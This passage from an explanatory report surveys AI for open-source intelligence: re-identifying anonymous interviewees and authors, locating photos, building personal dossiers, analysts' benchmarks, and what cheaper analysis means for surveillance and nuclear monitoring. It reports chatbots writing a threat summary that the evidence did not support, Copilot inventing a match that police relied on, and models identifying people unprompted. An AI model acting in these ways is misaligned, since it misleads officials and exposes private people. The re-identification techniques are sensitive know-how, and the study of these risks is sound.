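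They also found that models may identify people without being asked to. In one set of tests, the user asked only for an ordinary analysis, such as whether customers who write reviews spend more. One person appeared in both tables, anonymously in one of them. Claude 4.5 pointed out the match in 70% to 80% of cases, depending on the type of clue, and GPT-5 in 0% to 25%. The tables had only ten rows each, which made the match easy to notice.

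### Interviews with the names removed

Evidence about people who had not publicly linked their identities comes mainly from interviews that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, published in December 2025. An AI interviewer asked 1,250 professionals, including 125 scientists, how they used AI at work. Anthropic removed some identifying details before releasing the transcripts.

Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, selected 24 scientists who had discussed published work in interviews and found the publications of six. Some were single-author theses, which identified the interviewee. Each attempt cost less than 50 cents and took about four minutes. Lermen and colleagues then tried to identify 33 of the interviewed scientists and judged that their agent had identified nine. The agent also named two others whose academic profiles contradicted the transcripts. Ko and colleagues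 confirmed six, but cannot tell whether these are the same six that Li found.

Wen and Li searched all 1,250 transcripts and found 43 matches, or 3.4%. They counted a match only if the same name came up in at least three of four separate runs. This figure is probably a better guide to the risk for ordinary professionals than the 67% from Hacker News, though it could be too low because the test was strict and mostly used a small model, GPT-5.4-mini. Some matches could also be wrong, since a model may make the same wrong guess several times. In all these studies, researchers judged the matches without confirmation from the interviewees.

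Li told Anthropic about the problem the day after the release. The company replied that participants had consented to having their raw transcripts published, and described the redaction as "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". But the AI interviewer had assured people in the general workforce group that nothing they said would be personally attributed to them. Some of the scientists admitted doubting their technical skills or criticised their colleagues. Others described uses of AI that might break an employer's or a journal's rules. Li expects more of the scientists to become identifiable as the papers they discussed are published.

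### Recognising an author without searching

Cutting off web access doesn't remove the risk. Wen and Li turned off search for three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and still found that they named 15% to 28% of the people in the artificial interviews. The models had apparently learned enough about those people during training.

Models can also recognise people by how they write. Iyyer (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, gave models a single text and asked who wrote it. The models had no web access, list of candidates or other writing samples. The texts included about 15,000 anonymous reviews written for the 2020 ICML, a machine learning conference. The reviews had never been public, so the models could not have memorised them. Claude Fable 5.2 correctly named who wrote 55% of the reviews. It also gave the right username for 69% of comments by Reddit users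 who had posted more than 500 times in the past year.

The reviews came from 3,342 people, according to a Chinese press report on the study (一水, 2026, *审稿人匿名的时代结束了！Claude一句话就能找出谁是谁*). The other models' scores ranged from 49% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 5% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. On 398 private reviews from other venues, Fable 5.2 scored 56%.

These results concern people who write a great deal online. Accuracy depended on how much of an author's writing was in the training data, and models could predict fairly well which authors they would recognise. The subject of a review also reduces the number of possible authors, because only a limited number of researchers are qualified to assess a given paper. Someone who rarely posts under any name is in much less danger from this method.

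Conversations with chatbots can also reveal who people are. Some services hide users' identities from the AI company but still pass on what they type. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (Pham, Sheils and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a company could link such messages to a user's earlier conversations. It could do so at least once for about 50% to 75% of users in a collection of programming sessions, and for up to 10% in a collection of general chats. These figures assume that the system may mistake one in ten unknown users for a known one, which would be far too many for most purposes.

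### Photographs and faces

A photograph file may contain the camera's coordinates, but models can often estimate the location from the picture alone. They tend to start with landscape and architecture, which may suggest a country or region, and then use small details such as a shop sign, which may identify the street. *Not Where You Think* (2026) tested this on 525 ordinary images from around the world and found that precise estimates relied mostly on such small details.

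How accurately AI models can locate a photograph depends on the picture and on what else the searcher knows. *Evaluation of Geolocation Capabilities of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the best model placed up to 49% of street-level images within one kilometre of their true location. *AI Knows Where You Are* (2025) tested images from South Korea. Given the image alone, the best model placed only 3.5% within 100 metres. When the researchers added captions with revealing details, the top models placed more than 45% within one kilometre. For Meta's LLaMA, a weaker model, such captions raised the share placed within 20 kilometres from 28% to 83%. Both tests date from June 2025, so current models may do better.

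Captions matter because people rarely post a picture without text. A searcher can also compare several pictures from the same account, or combine a picture with the city and job that a model has inferred from the user's posts.

*Doxing via the Lens* (2025) separates two kinds of harm. One comes from pictures of an identifiable person, which show where that person was, perhaps only briefly. The other comes from pictures taken at home, which can reveal where a family lives even if nobody is in them, and that information stays useful until the family moves.

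Face search can put a name to an unidentified face. The software turns the face into a list of numbers and compares it with the faces in an index of photographs. Casoria and Romano describe PimEyes, a commercial service that does this. If PimEyes matches the face in an anonymous snapshot to one on a company's staff page, the page can reveal the person's name.

It's hard to say how often such services are right, because Casoria and Romano did not test PimEyes and the other studies discussed here do not measure face search. A larger index is also likely to contain more strangers who seem to match, as with the name directory in the earlier example.

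### From a name to a dossier

Once a searcher has a name, an agent can collect everything public about that person. *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling* (Paleka, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) tested this on people who had agreed to be investigated. Agents and professional investigators had to answer intrusive questions about the volunteers' families, relationships and locations. The agents did as well as the professionals at one eighteenth of the cost, or about $16 compared with nearly $300, according to 爱范儿's *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026).

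The researchers also had an agent write full dossiers on about 140 people, at roughly $100 each. The average dossier contained 12,800 words and 12 photographs. The 89 volunteers who read theirs in full rated the accuracy 8.2 out of 10 on average, and 27% thought the contents could seriously harm them or people close to them. One dossier listed the dates of two relationships, and the overlap exposed an affair the volunteer had thought was well hidden. Another gave a home address the volunteer did not believe was recorded anywhere online.

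The volunteers estimated that a person would need a median of 30 hours to compile a dossier, but nobody timed the work. They could judge whether a statement about themselves was true, but a stranger who ordered a dossier could not easily tell which parts were wrong.

### What individuals and platforms can do

Lermen and colleagues advise users to ask whether a team of smart investigators could identify them from details in their posts, such as a city, a job, a conference or an unusual hobby. Someone who needs to stay anonymous would have to leave out most such details. That would be a real loss in places such as patients' forums, which are useful largely because people describe their own circumstances.

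Switching to a new account may offer less protection than people expect. In the test with split Reddit histories, Lermen and colleagues removed a year of comments between the two halves, and the system still matched a third of the users at 99% precision.

Organisations that publish interviews or chat logs usually rely on software that masks names and places. Wen and Li tested several defences on 143 of their interviews. On average, models identified 75% of the people from the original interviews and 62% after masking. For 85% of the masked interviews, at least one model still identified the person, because ordinary phrases about a role or a project revealed who it was. Replacing true details with plausible false ones cut the average to 34%. Some models still gave the right name and explained the resulting contradictions as transcription errors.

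In *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, Li, Wen and Li (2026) had a model rewrite only the passages that risked identifying someone. They tested this on 53 of Anthropic's interviews that agents had traced to a person or a small group. Depending on the model, agents still identified 26 to 40 of them after standard masking, but only zero to seven after the best versions of the rewriting. The rewritten text kept 72% to 76% of the information the researchers wanted to preserve, compared with 96% for masking. A stricter method that adds random noise prevented every identification at its strongest setting, but preserved none of that information.

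The rewriting is not guaranteed to work against stronger models. Li and colleagues tested it against agents that searched the web for facts and ran on older models than the ones that recognised the ICML reviewers. It may therefore work less well against a model that can recognise the author's style.

Photographs can be altered in a similar way. *Not Where You Think* describes a tool that picks a plausible false location and edits a few small details to suggest it. The edits made several models much less able to locate photographs precisely. This may suit someone who only wants to share a holiday picture, but investigators who rely on photographs as evidence would have another kind of forgery to look out for.

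Platforms can limit how quickly outsiders download user data, detect automated collection and restrict bulk exports. Lermen and colleagues consider such limits the most effective short-term measure. They trust refusals by AI models less, partly because open-weight models can run without any supervision. But access limits mainly protect future posts. A new download limit would not affect the public archives of old comments from which Lermen and colleagues drew their split Reddit histories.

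## How well AI does an analyst's work, and how it goes wrong

An open-source analyst collects material, discards what is irrelevant, translates the rest, extracts details, verifies them, judges what they mean and writes a report. Researchers have tested AI unevenly across these stages. In their review of 74 studies, Palmieri and colleagues counted 14 that deal mainly with collection and 12 with analysis, but only six with verification and five with reporting. They found no shared benchmark for comparing systems.

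Much of the detail here comes from three studies from 2026. Chen, Feng and colleagues based *CyberThreat-Eval* on the daily work of Microsoft's threat analysts, who turn public reports of hacking into briefings for customers. Casoria and Romano tested their profiling system on volunteers' real accounts. In *Evaluating the Reliability of LLMs in OSINT Investigations*, Baloyi, Siphambili and colleagues gave chatbots a case file about a fictional group, the CtrlZ Society.

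| Test | Material | Size | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Real articles about cyber attacks | 488 articles to filter, 55 to research further, 412 to write about | GPT-4o, o3-mini and two fine-tuned models |
| Casoria and Romano | Real Facebook and LinkedIn profiles | 14 cybersecurity professionals | GPT-4o mini, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 |
| Baloyi and colleagues | Synthetic posts, documents and a domain record | One fictional group | Eight chatbots, including Claude 3 and Qwen 2.5 |

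None of these models is current. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and OpenAI now offers GPT-6 Astra, which can research a topic online and draft a summary. The low scores below show what models could do one or two years ago. Newer models probably do better, though the kinds of mistake are likely to change more slowly than the scores.

### Collecting and filtering

To test collection, Chen and colleagues gave each model 55 articles and had it search the web for pages that added information. GPT-4o found about 3.5 useful pages per article and o3-mini found three. The two models with extra training on security data found fewer than 0.4. Another AI model classified a page as useful if it added any new detail, whether or not the detail was true.

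Filtering was harder. The published rates imply that analysts thought 99 of the 488 articles worth pursuing. When GPT-4o read the full articles, it kept all 99 but also 227 others, so 30% of the articles it kept were worth pursuing, compared with 20% of the full set. This cut the analysts' reading by about a third. o3-mini, working from short descriptions, kept only 226 articles but missed nine of the 99. The models' priority scores for accepted articles matched the analysts' scores only 55% to 60% of the time.

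Results were much better in an older test that Palmieri and colleagues describe. GPT-4 scored 0.94 on F1, the combined measure of precision and recall, at deciding whether a tweet was about cybersecurity. But that is easier to judge than whether an article deserves several hours of an analyst's time.

### Translating and extracting

None of the 74 studies tested AI on foreign-language open-source material at scale. This is a serious gap because, as Palmieri and colleagues note, most of the relevant messages in many security settings are not in English. They may also be full of slang and code words. A translation can read well and still get a supplier's name slightly wrong, which may prevent a match with a company register.

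AI extracts details well when they are written out plainly. From the 14 volunteers' profiles, Casoria and Romano's system extracted 711 correct items and 15 false ones, and missed 25. It took about eight and a half minutes and cost about 16 cents per person. A conventional program for recognising names, places and dates found 536 of the correct items but added 4,930 wrong ones. Most of the AI system's omissions came from the longest profile, where it listed only 12 of 28 professional certificates.

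Fifteen errors among 14 people is about one false item per profile. That may be tolerable if an analyst checks each profile, but less so if another program uses the profiles automatically. The volunteers judged both the extracted items and the system's inferences. Their high marks for the inferences are weaker evidence than their marks for the items. People can easily tell whether a listed job or degree is right, but they may agree with a description of themselves just because it is flattering or vague.

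Chen and colleagues had models extract technical traces of an attack, such as internet addresses and the codes that identify malicious files. Between 82% and 88% of what the three larger models extracted was correct, but the published tables don't show what share of the traces the models missed. The models did far worse at identifying which techniques from a standard catalogue the attackers had used, a task that often requires inferring the technique from a description of what happened rather than copying text from the page. At most 35% of the techniques a model listed were correct, and no model found more than 23% of the techniques used.

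### Verifying

Only one complete system in the review had a measured rate of invented statements. It used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which looked up passages in a purpose-built collection before answering. About 4% of its statements were fabricated or unsupported, which would mean about two in a report of 50 statements. It also failed to complete 11% of its tasks.

Palmieri and colleagues treat 4% as a best case because the collection was carefully chosen. The data are private, so nobody else can repeat the test. They also found no study that combines checking claims against several sources, recording where each claim came from and testing for deliberately false material.

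### Judging and reporting

AI can do very well in exams about this work. Palmieri and colleagues found that GPT-4o scored 91% on 2,000 multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity, while 30 human experts averaged 72%. Yet when Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4o to identify attack techniques in real articles, only 28% of its answers were right. Unlike people taking a multiple-choice exam, analysts don't get a short list of options that is certain to include the right answer.

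Models also wrote accounts of 412 incidents, and an AI judge scored the accounts out of five. The judge had agreed with human experts more than 95% of the time in a check on about 100 articles. o3-mini scored 4.6 for accuracy when explaining how an attack happened, but 3.7 when describing who was behind it. Its descriptions of the attackers scored 4.8 for clarity but only 3.0 for crediting sources, which would make them hard to check.

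Microsoft's analysts use an agent that checks a model's findings against outside databases and takes in corrections from experts. Chen and colleagues write that it raised the precision of extracted traces by 26 percentage points, but their detailed results show gains of only two to five points. The agent also raised o3-mini's precision on attack techniques from 35% to 42%, while recall fell slightly. It is too unreliable to work alone, but it can still help someone who knows the subject. One expert was impressed that it had noticed a security flaw in a brand of router, which the expert had missed after reading several articles.

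### Invented and misattributed facts

In January 2026 the chief constable of West Midlands Police in England admitted that an AI tool had invented a football match. The force had used the supposed match to help justify banning supporters of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a game in Birmingham, Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error* reports. Officers had searched for information with Microsoft's Copilot, according to an official inspection report that Commsrisk quotes. Copilot made up a match between Maccabi and the London club West Ham. The two clubs had never played each other, and West Ham had a different opponent on the supposed date, Gizmodo notes.

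Anyone could have caught the error by looking up West Ham's fixtures. The chief constable spent weeks denying that the force had used AI. The force later apologised and suspended the tool, according to the OECD's *AI Hallucination in Police Report Leads to Fan Ban and Public Apology* (2026). Microsoft could not reproduce the mistake. The same question may produce a different answer the next day, so an investigator who doesn't save the original output may be unable to show where a claim came from.

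AI can also attach real facts to the wrong person or thing. In *Trust but Verify* (Robinson, Heisler and Stummvoll, 2025), an analyst in Toronto describes asking Google's Gemini to research the analyst's own name. Gemini found the analyst's investigative work and earlier acting career but concluded that they belonged to two different people. In the CtrlZ Society test, many of the chatbots suggested that the group was in Iceland because the company that had registered the group's web address was based there. When asked about possible mistakes, all of them acknowledged that this might be wrong, but a reader who doesn't ask may see only the guess.

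### Forced narratives

A forced narrative fits the evidence to a conclusion it doesn't support. Baloyi and colleagues first asked the eight chatbots whether the CtrlZ Society had links to foreign intelligence services, and all eight replied that there was no evidence of this. The researchers also told the chatbots that several analysts considered the group extremist. The chatbots disagreed, although the results table marks Mistral as partly swayed.

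They then asked for a short intelligence-style summary saying that the group was a credible and imminent threat. The results table marks five of the eight as complying, though the text names only four and says most refused. Meta's chatbot called the group a "credible and increasingly imminent threat" to government and company systems.

The wording of the request seems to have made the difference, since the chatbots could resist a leading question but several followed an instruction that already contained the answer. An official who asks for "a summary of the threat from this group" may get one regardless of the evidence. Asking for the evidence on both sides before any conclusion would be safer. The test shows that forced narratives can happen, but not how often. It covered only one fictional group, and the researchers rated most answers only as high, medium or low.

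### Circular sourcing and planted data

Analysts usually trust a claim more when several sources agree. This check fails when the sources all copied the same original, a problem called circular sourcing. Suppose a news site repeats an invented fact from a police report, and two blogs repeat the news site. An agent that searches for confirmation will find three pages that agree. They amount to one piece of evidence, but the agent can find this out only by tracing each page back to its source. This can be impossible if the original page has since changed or disappeared. Palmieri and colleagues found no study that saved copies of its sources to guard against this.

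Open sources also contain many falsehoods before any AI reads them. One study in the review examined 1.96 million tweets from 48 communities that share open-source intelligence, mostly about the war in Ukraine, and classed 9% as misinformation. No study has measured the combined error when a model that sometimes invents facts reads sources that are partly false.

Some falsehoods are planted. In another study, researchers trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to write fake reports about cyber threats. Ten professional threat hunters judged the fake reports true about as often as the real ones. Software also added the false details to a graph of known threats, where later searches could return them as facts. Ten people is a small sample, but the model was very weak by current standards, so convincing fakes are probably much easier to produce now. Researchers have tested AI agents for open-source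 intelligence only on material they assumed to be genuine, so we know little about how an agent would cope with a target who knows someone is looking.

### People who trust the output

A human check catches these errors only if the person is willing to overrule the machine. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output. According to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), it leads people to act on wrong advice or to miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. Frequent false alarms can instead lead people to ignore the tool.

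*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants classified pictures of aircraft as friendly or hostile, then saw a suggestion and could change their answer. When an AI's suggestion was wrong, cadets switched to it an estimated 8% of the time and the public 18%. The paper's headline rates of 3.9% and 9.0% are lower, apparently because they include rounds in which the suggestion was right.

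Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. However, the number of trials suggests that this figure includes people who had already given the right answer and had nothing to change, so it is poor evidence that people distrust AI.

AI can also mislead experts. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts assessed tissue samples with help from an AI. In 560 assessments, its advice led them to correct 29 wrong judgements but to abandon 38 right ones (7% of all assessments). Reading tissue samples is very different from checking a company's ownership, so that rate may not apply to analysts' work.

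The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of automation bias in nine studies and none in four. The effect was much weaker when experts did tasks from their own jobs. Many of the studies that found it used online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly. An analyst with hundreds of alerts to clear before a shift ends may have a similar reason to hurry. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion if doing so took extra effort.

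Having people decide before they see the AI's answer can reduce over-reliance, according to research cited in *Trusting the Tool*. Explanations can make over-reliance worse, but they help when they make an answer easy to check. A link to the exact line in a company register is therefore probably more useful to an analyst than a paragraph of the model's reasoning. None of the studies of open-source agents in Palmieri and colleagues' review measured whether human oversight worked.

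### Searching a large population for a rare target

When targets are rare, even an accurate tool can be wrong about most of the people it flags, as with matching accounts. Suppose an agency screens 10 million people, of whom 100 are real targets, with a tool that detects 99% of the targets and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. The tool would flag 99 targets and about 10,000 other people.

- Real targets flagged: 100 × 0.99 = 99
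- Innocent people flagged: 9,999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 10,000
- Share of flags that are right: 99 / 10,099 ≈ 1%

The agency could truthfully say that its tool classifies 99.9% of people correctly, even though about 99% of the people it flags are innocent. A flag multiplies the odds that someone is a target by 990, but only one person in 100,000 is a target to begin with.

Raising the detection rate barely helps, since a tool that caught every target would find only one more. For half the flags to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 100,000. Searching a smaller group is often more practical. If other evidence first narrowed the population to 10,000 people, including all 100 targets, the same tool would flag 99 targets and about ten innocent people, so about 91% of its flags would be right.

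A false-alarm rate of 0.1% is also optimistic. In Chen and colleagues' filtering test, the models wrongly accepted between 35% and 67% of the irrelevant articles. Filtering articles is a different task, and accepting too many may have been sensible there. But an agency that wants to rely on such a low rate has to measure it on many thousands of people it knows to be innocent.

### When the tool only ranks leads

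The tool is much more useful if it only ranks leads for a person to check. If each check takes half an hour, going through all 10,099 flags would take one analyst almost three years, but checking the top 500 names would take about six weeks. If the tool ranked well enough to put 50 of the real targets among those 500, one name in ten would be a real target. That is far too few to justify acting against everyone on the list, but it is a good rate for a search.

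The check also works as a second test. The table shows the results if reviewers check every flag and recognise 90% of the real targets. Those results depend mostly on how often reviewers wrongly confirm an innocent person as a target.

| Innocent people wrongly confirmed | Real targets confirmed | Innocent people confirmed | Share of confirmations that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 89 | 10 | 90% |
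| 1% | 89 | 100 | 47% |
| 10% | 89 | 1,000 | 8% |

The better results in this table require reviewers to open the original records and consult sources that the tool didn't use. If they read only the tool's summary, they will probably repeat its mistakes. Even with these checks, reviewers would have to look into the lives of about 10,000 innocent people, and some of those they wrongly confirm could face serious consequences.

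Ranking also makes missed targets hard to notice, because nobody looks at the names near the bottom. A team can estimate how many it is missing by checking a random sample of low-ranked names, but targets are so rare that the sample would have to be very large.

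## What cheaper analysis changes about who can watch whom

A police force with legal permission to follow a thousand people can follow only as many as it has officers for. Cost, as well as law, has therefore limited surveillance and protected anyone who did not seem important enough to justify the expense.

### What it cost to follow someone

The US Supreme Court case *United States v. Jones* (2012) concerned a suspect whose car police had tracked for 28 days with a GPS device. Justice Samuel Alito wrote that before computers "the greatest protections of privacy were neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical". Following a car for four weeks would have taken a large team, several vehicles and perhaps an aircraft, so police would have done it only in an unusually important investigation.

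Alito gave no figures, but Bankston and Soltani (2014) calculated some in *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance*. They started from an FBI agent's pay and benefits, about $50 per working hour. Covert pursuit by car takes five vehicles to cover every direction the suspect might take. Two agents need an hour to fit a GPS device and another hour to remove it, and the tracking service costs about $40 a month.

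| Method | Cost per hour over 28 days | Total for 28 days |
|---|---|---|
| One agent on foot | $50 | $33,600 |
| Five cars, covertly | $275 | $184,800 |
| One car following a radio beeper | $105 | $70,760 |
| GPS device | $0.36 | $240 |
| Location data from the cheapest phone company | $0.04 | $30 |

The beeper, a transmitter hidden in the suspect's car, saved fairly little because two agents still had to follow the car. GPS cut the cost by a factor of about 300 because nobody had to follow it. When the Court ruled, the FBI had about 3,000 GPS trackers in use. Following that many people covertly would have taken 15,000 agents working around the clock, and the bureau had 13,785. If agents worked 50 hours a week, the job would take about 50,000.

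The law professor Harry Surden had argued that such costs work like an unwritten right, which new technology can remove without any change in the law. Bankston and Soltani proposed that courts step in whenever a new technique is at least ten times cheaper than the old one. They admit the threshold is somewhat arbitrary. The outcome would also depend on which older technique a court chose for comparison. For example, two fivefold cost cuts in a row would make surveillance 25 times cheaper, but neither cut would reach the threshold alone.

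### Reading what has piled up

Bankston and Soltani's figures cover the cost of collecting locations but not the cost of reviewing them, which AI now reduces.

Governments hold a lot of information that no one has read. FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crimes unit, receives about four million reports of suspicious activity a year and reads almost none of them, according to McKenzie in *Cheap cognition and the end of practical obscurity, with Garrison Lovely*. The reports are not open-source, but they show that governments can collect far more than they read. If a person took 15 minutes to read each one, a year's reports would take a million hours, or $50 million at $50 an hour. In *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, Dwarkesh Patel gives a price for a fairly good open model of ten cents per million tokens, the fragments of text that models process. If a report is 2,000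 tokens long, the model could read all four million for about $800, not counting the cost of writing up or checking anything.

Yank-Jacobs (2026), in *The age of spying*, borrows a distinction from Zoe Hitzig, a former OpenAI researcher, between surveillance, which records what people do, and spying, which works out what they think and intend. Governments could already surveil whole populations, but spying took too much skilled attention to use on more than a few people. Schneier (2026), in *The Realities of AI Video Surveillance*, also expects AI to make spying a mass activity, and notes that people can now ask an AI ordinary questions about video footage. Anthropic raised a similar concern in February 2026 when it objected to the use of its models for mass domestic surveillance.

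The agent that Lermen and colleagues tested did the work of identifying people for $1 to $4 per profile, which could take a person hours. If a human investigator needed five hours per account at $50 an hour, investigating 100,000 accounts would cost $25 million, compared with $100,000 to $400,000 for the agent.

| Method | Cost per account | Cost for 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Human investigator | $250 | $25 million |
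| AI agent | $1–4 | $100,000–400,000 |
| AI agent, with a half-hour human check of every name it gives | $20–23 | About $2.0–2.3 million |

The human investigation would take 500,000 hours, or about 190 people working an FBI agent's hours for a year. Few organisations could do that, but a fairly small company could afford the AI agent. The five hours are an assumption, and the real saving could well be smaller. When Paleka and colleagues paid professionals to investigate volunteers, AI agents did the same job for an eighteenth of the price.

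The last row assumes that the agent names someone for 74% of the accounts, as it did in the Hacker News test. About 7,400 of those names would be wrong, and probably more among ordinary accounts. Checking them would cost far more than the search itself. Cheap analysis therefore saves the most money for those who care least about mistakes, such as a secret police force willing to accuse the wrong people, because they can skip the checks. A newspaper that could face a libel suit has to pay for them.

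Similar arithmetic applies to video. Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) points out that nobody would pay for officers to watch every block and shop around the clock, noting what people carry and who is with them. AI could do much of this through cameras. Dwarkesh Patel estimates that processing one frame every ten seconds from all 100 million surveillance cameras in America would cost about $30 billion a year, or roughly $300 per camera. If prices fall tenfold each year, as Patel expects, the same processing would cost $300 million a year two years later. But the estimate leaves out the cost of getting the footage. Many of the cameras presumably belong to shops, landlords and households, which would have to hand it over.

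### The case that cheap tools spread power

Cheaper analysis may matter most to journalists, small states and ordinary citizens, who could not afford it before, because large intelligence services already had thousands of analysts. A country without satellites or many linguists can buy an archived satellite image for $40 and have a model translate a rival's newspapers. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) notes that state surveillance systems already include abilities now widely available through language models, such as sorting texts, mapping social networks and writing code.

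People outside government made good use of cheap sources before language models arrived. In 2019, Defense One's *Today, Everyone's a Nuclear Spy* counted 17 major groups or individuals that tracked illicit nuclear activity. One hobbyist, a coin dealer in Tennessee, had made one of the most detailed maps of North Korea.

In 2015 an Iranian opposition group tried to stop the nuclear deal with Iran by announcing that a company called Maritan was hiding a nuclear facility under its Tehran office. Within a week, and without secret data or any authority over the company, a team led by the researcher Jeffrey Lewis showed that the evidence was false. Satellite images showed no construction at the site, a 3-D model showed that the space was too small for the machinery, and the group had copied its photograph of a lead door from a commercial website. The team also found a man who had visited the office,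 who told them that Maritan regularly brought foreign contractors there.

David Brin's *The Challenge of an Open Society*, a chapter from a 1990s book, describes two imaginary cities where cameras cover every street. Only the police see the pictures in one city, while in the other anyone can call up any camera, including those in police headquarters. In the second city, an officer arresting a teenage shoplifter is careful to respect her rights because thousands of people may be watching. Brin believes that laws against cameras would fail because the rich and powerful would keep using them in secret, and that the only real choice is therefore whether everyone else can look too.

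### The case that other things become scarce

Schneier (2008), in *The Myth of the "Transparent Society"*, replied that equal access to information does not produce equal power. A police officer who sees your identity card can search databases, create a record in your name or put you on a watchlist, but seeing the officer's card gives you no comparable power. Schneier compares existing power to an exponent that determines what new information is worth. Nobody has measured such an exponent. As an illustration, if everyone's information doubled, its value would double for someone with an exponent of one and increase eightfold for someone with an exponent of three.

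Brin's *In Defense of a Transparent Society* answered that powerful people exploit such differences most easily when they can act in secret. Free societies have dealt with this by setting powerful groups against each other, such as regulators against companies. Citizens can also increase their power by joining together in campaigning organisations.

One of Schneier's own examples supports both of them. In 2005 New York police arrested 17-year-old Erik Crespo over a shooting, which he had undoubtedly committed. Crespo secretly recorded his interrogation on an MP3 player, and the detective later denied under oath that the interrogation had taken place. After the defence produced the recording, prosecutors reduced their offer from 15 years in prison to seven, and the detective faced perjury charges. A cheap gadget had let a teenager disprove a detective's sworn testimony, as Brin would hope.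 But it worked only because a court was willing to consider the evidence, and Crespo still went to prison.

The argument from scarce inputs applies Schneier's point to AI. Surveillance requires data, analysis and a means of acting on the results. While analysis was expensive, it limited even agencies that had plenty of data and authority. Once analysis is cheap, the advantage goes to whoever has the data and the means to act on the results.

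Data can already cost much more than analysis. SkyFi's price for a year of AIS positions for all vessels, $257,250, would cover the cost of having an AI agent investigate at least 64,000 online profiles. Sellers can also cut customers off, as satellite companies sometimes do. Reporters have achieved a lot with brokers' free samples, but a sample covers only the places and dates the broker chose. The US military has been able to buy continuing supplies of location data. ACLU and CDT's court filing *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026) describes how X-Mode sold military customers location data from phone apps, including Muslim prayer and dating apps.

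Cheaper analysis may also weaken a check on governments, which is their need to employ people who can resist orders. Windows on Theory's *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (2026), a personal essay by an OpenAI researcher, points out that authoritarian governments used to need large, obedient bureaucracies. In East Germany, one percent of the population informed for the Stasi, the secret police, in addition to its full-time staff. Any of these people might leak information, stall or refuse an order, but an AI workforce might do none of this. If AI agents replaced the staff of the US tax agency, its leaders could order large-scale investigations of their political enemies. Each agent would see only its own case and might not be able to tell that its target was chosen for political reasons.

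Dwarkesh Patel reaches a similar conclusion by treating AI as leverage on the assets and authority people already have. Governments start with a monopoly on violence, so he doubts citizens will be able to use AI to check the state as effectively as the state can use it to monitor them. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) argues that AI extends the reach of authoritarian practices, lowers their cost and makes it harder to hold anyone accountable, but does not originate those practices.

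These are mostly predictions, and Windows on Theory has a reasonable reply to them, which is that AI can scale up oversight as well as surveillance. For example, an inspector could have a model review every search an agency's staff make, where a human team could only check a sample. However, the inspector would need access to the search records, which the agency may be able to classify.

Both arguments describe some cases well. Lewis's team could work from public sources, and publishing its findings was enough to discredit the claim. A politically motivated tax investigation requires private records and official power. The argument from scarce inputs fits private violence least well, because a stalker needs no bulk data or legal authority and may be able to do terrible harm with only an address.

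### Four tests

Who gains in a particular case depends partly on who has the data, who can analyse it, who can act on it, and who can hide from it.

Being legally allowed to buy data doesn't mean a watcher can afford enough of it. A journalist may be able to afford one day's ship positions to check a suspicious voyage, but building a pattern of life takes months or years of records. It also matters whether people can find out what data a watcher holds about them. The US Defense Intelligence Agency has bought the locations of phones in the United States and stored them in a separate database. ACLU and CDT report that the agency's staff need only internal approval to search it.

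AI has narrowed the gap most in analysis, though a model does not give its user an expert's judgement. In 2011, before such tools existed, a Georgetown University professor and his students suggested that China was hiding thousands more nuclear weapons in tunnels than US officials had estimated. They were wrong, but according to Defense One, their work led to congressional hearings and forced officials to spend time defending accurate figures. Amateurs can now produce such analyses much faster, so access to people who can spot the errors may become more valuable.

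The damage a mistake does depends on the watcher's ability to act, which includes arresting someone, refusing a visa or a loan, publishing a story and turning up at a house. ACLU and CDT count at least 12 people in the United States whom police wrongly arrested after relying on mistaken face recognition matches. A hobbyist who made the same error could have embarrassed or endangered those people but could not have arrested them. Brin, in *DAVID BRIN's transparency page*, asks whether what a government knows about people matters more than what it might do to them. If its actions matter more, rules on how officials may use a match could protect people even after the data have spread too widely to take back.

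Governments can often hide more easily than individuals. One analyst worked out the size of a North Korean nuclear device from the objects around it in an official photograph. The next warhead photograph showed an otherwise empty room, though according to Defense One, nobody knows whether the analysis prompted the change. Ordinary people can't easily remove such clues about themselves, because work and family life now leave records that other people control. In a 2023 Pew survey that Yank-Jacobs cites, 71% of Americans were concerned about how the government used their data, but 61% doubted that anything they did would make much difference.

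## Detecting weapons procurement and hidden nuclear work

Secret weapons programmes also leave records that other people control. New nuclear programmes have usually been unable to make all their own precision parts, so they buy some abroad. Every purchase involves a seller, a carrier and usually a customs office, and some of their records end up in commercial databases.

### What a covert programme leaves behind

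A nuclear weapon needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Producing either takes large plants that outsiders may notice, but a small laboratory may be enough to assemble the weapon. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) explains that monitoring has therefore long focused on the production of these materials. Satellites can photograph construction and sometimes detect heat, and scientific papers may reveal what a country's engineers are working on.

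Purchases are harder to interpret because most of the goods are dual-use, meaning they also have civilian uses. *Trick of the Trade* (Margolin, 2020) found that companies linked to Pakistan's nuclear programme often bought milling machines, valves, graphite powder and frequency inverters, which control the speed of motors. Ordinary factories buy all of these too. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting countries, lists the versions that need special controls, but shipping records rarely show which version was shipped.

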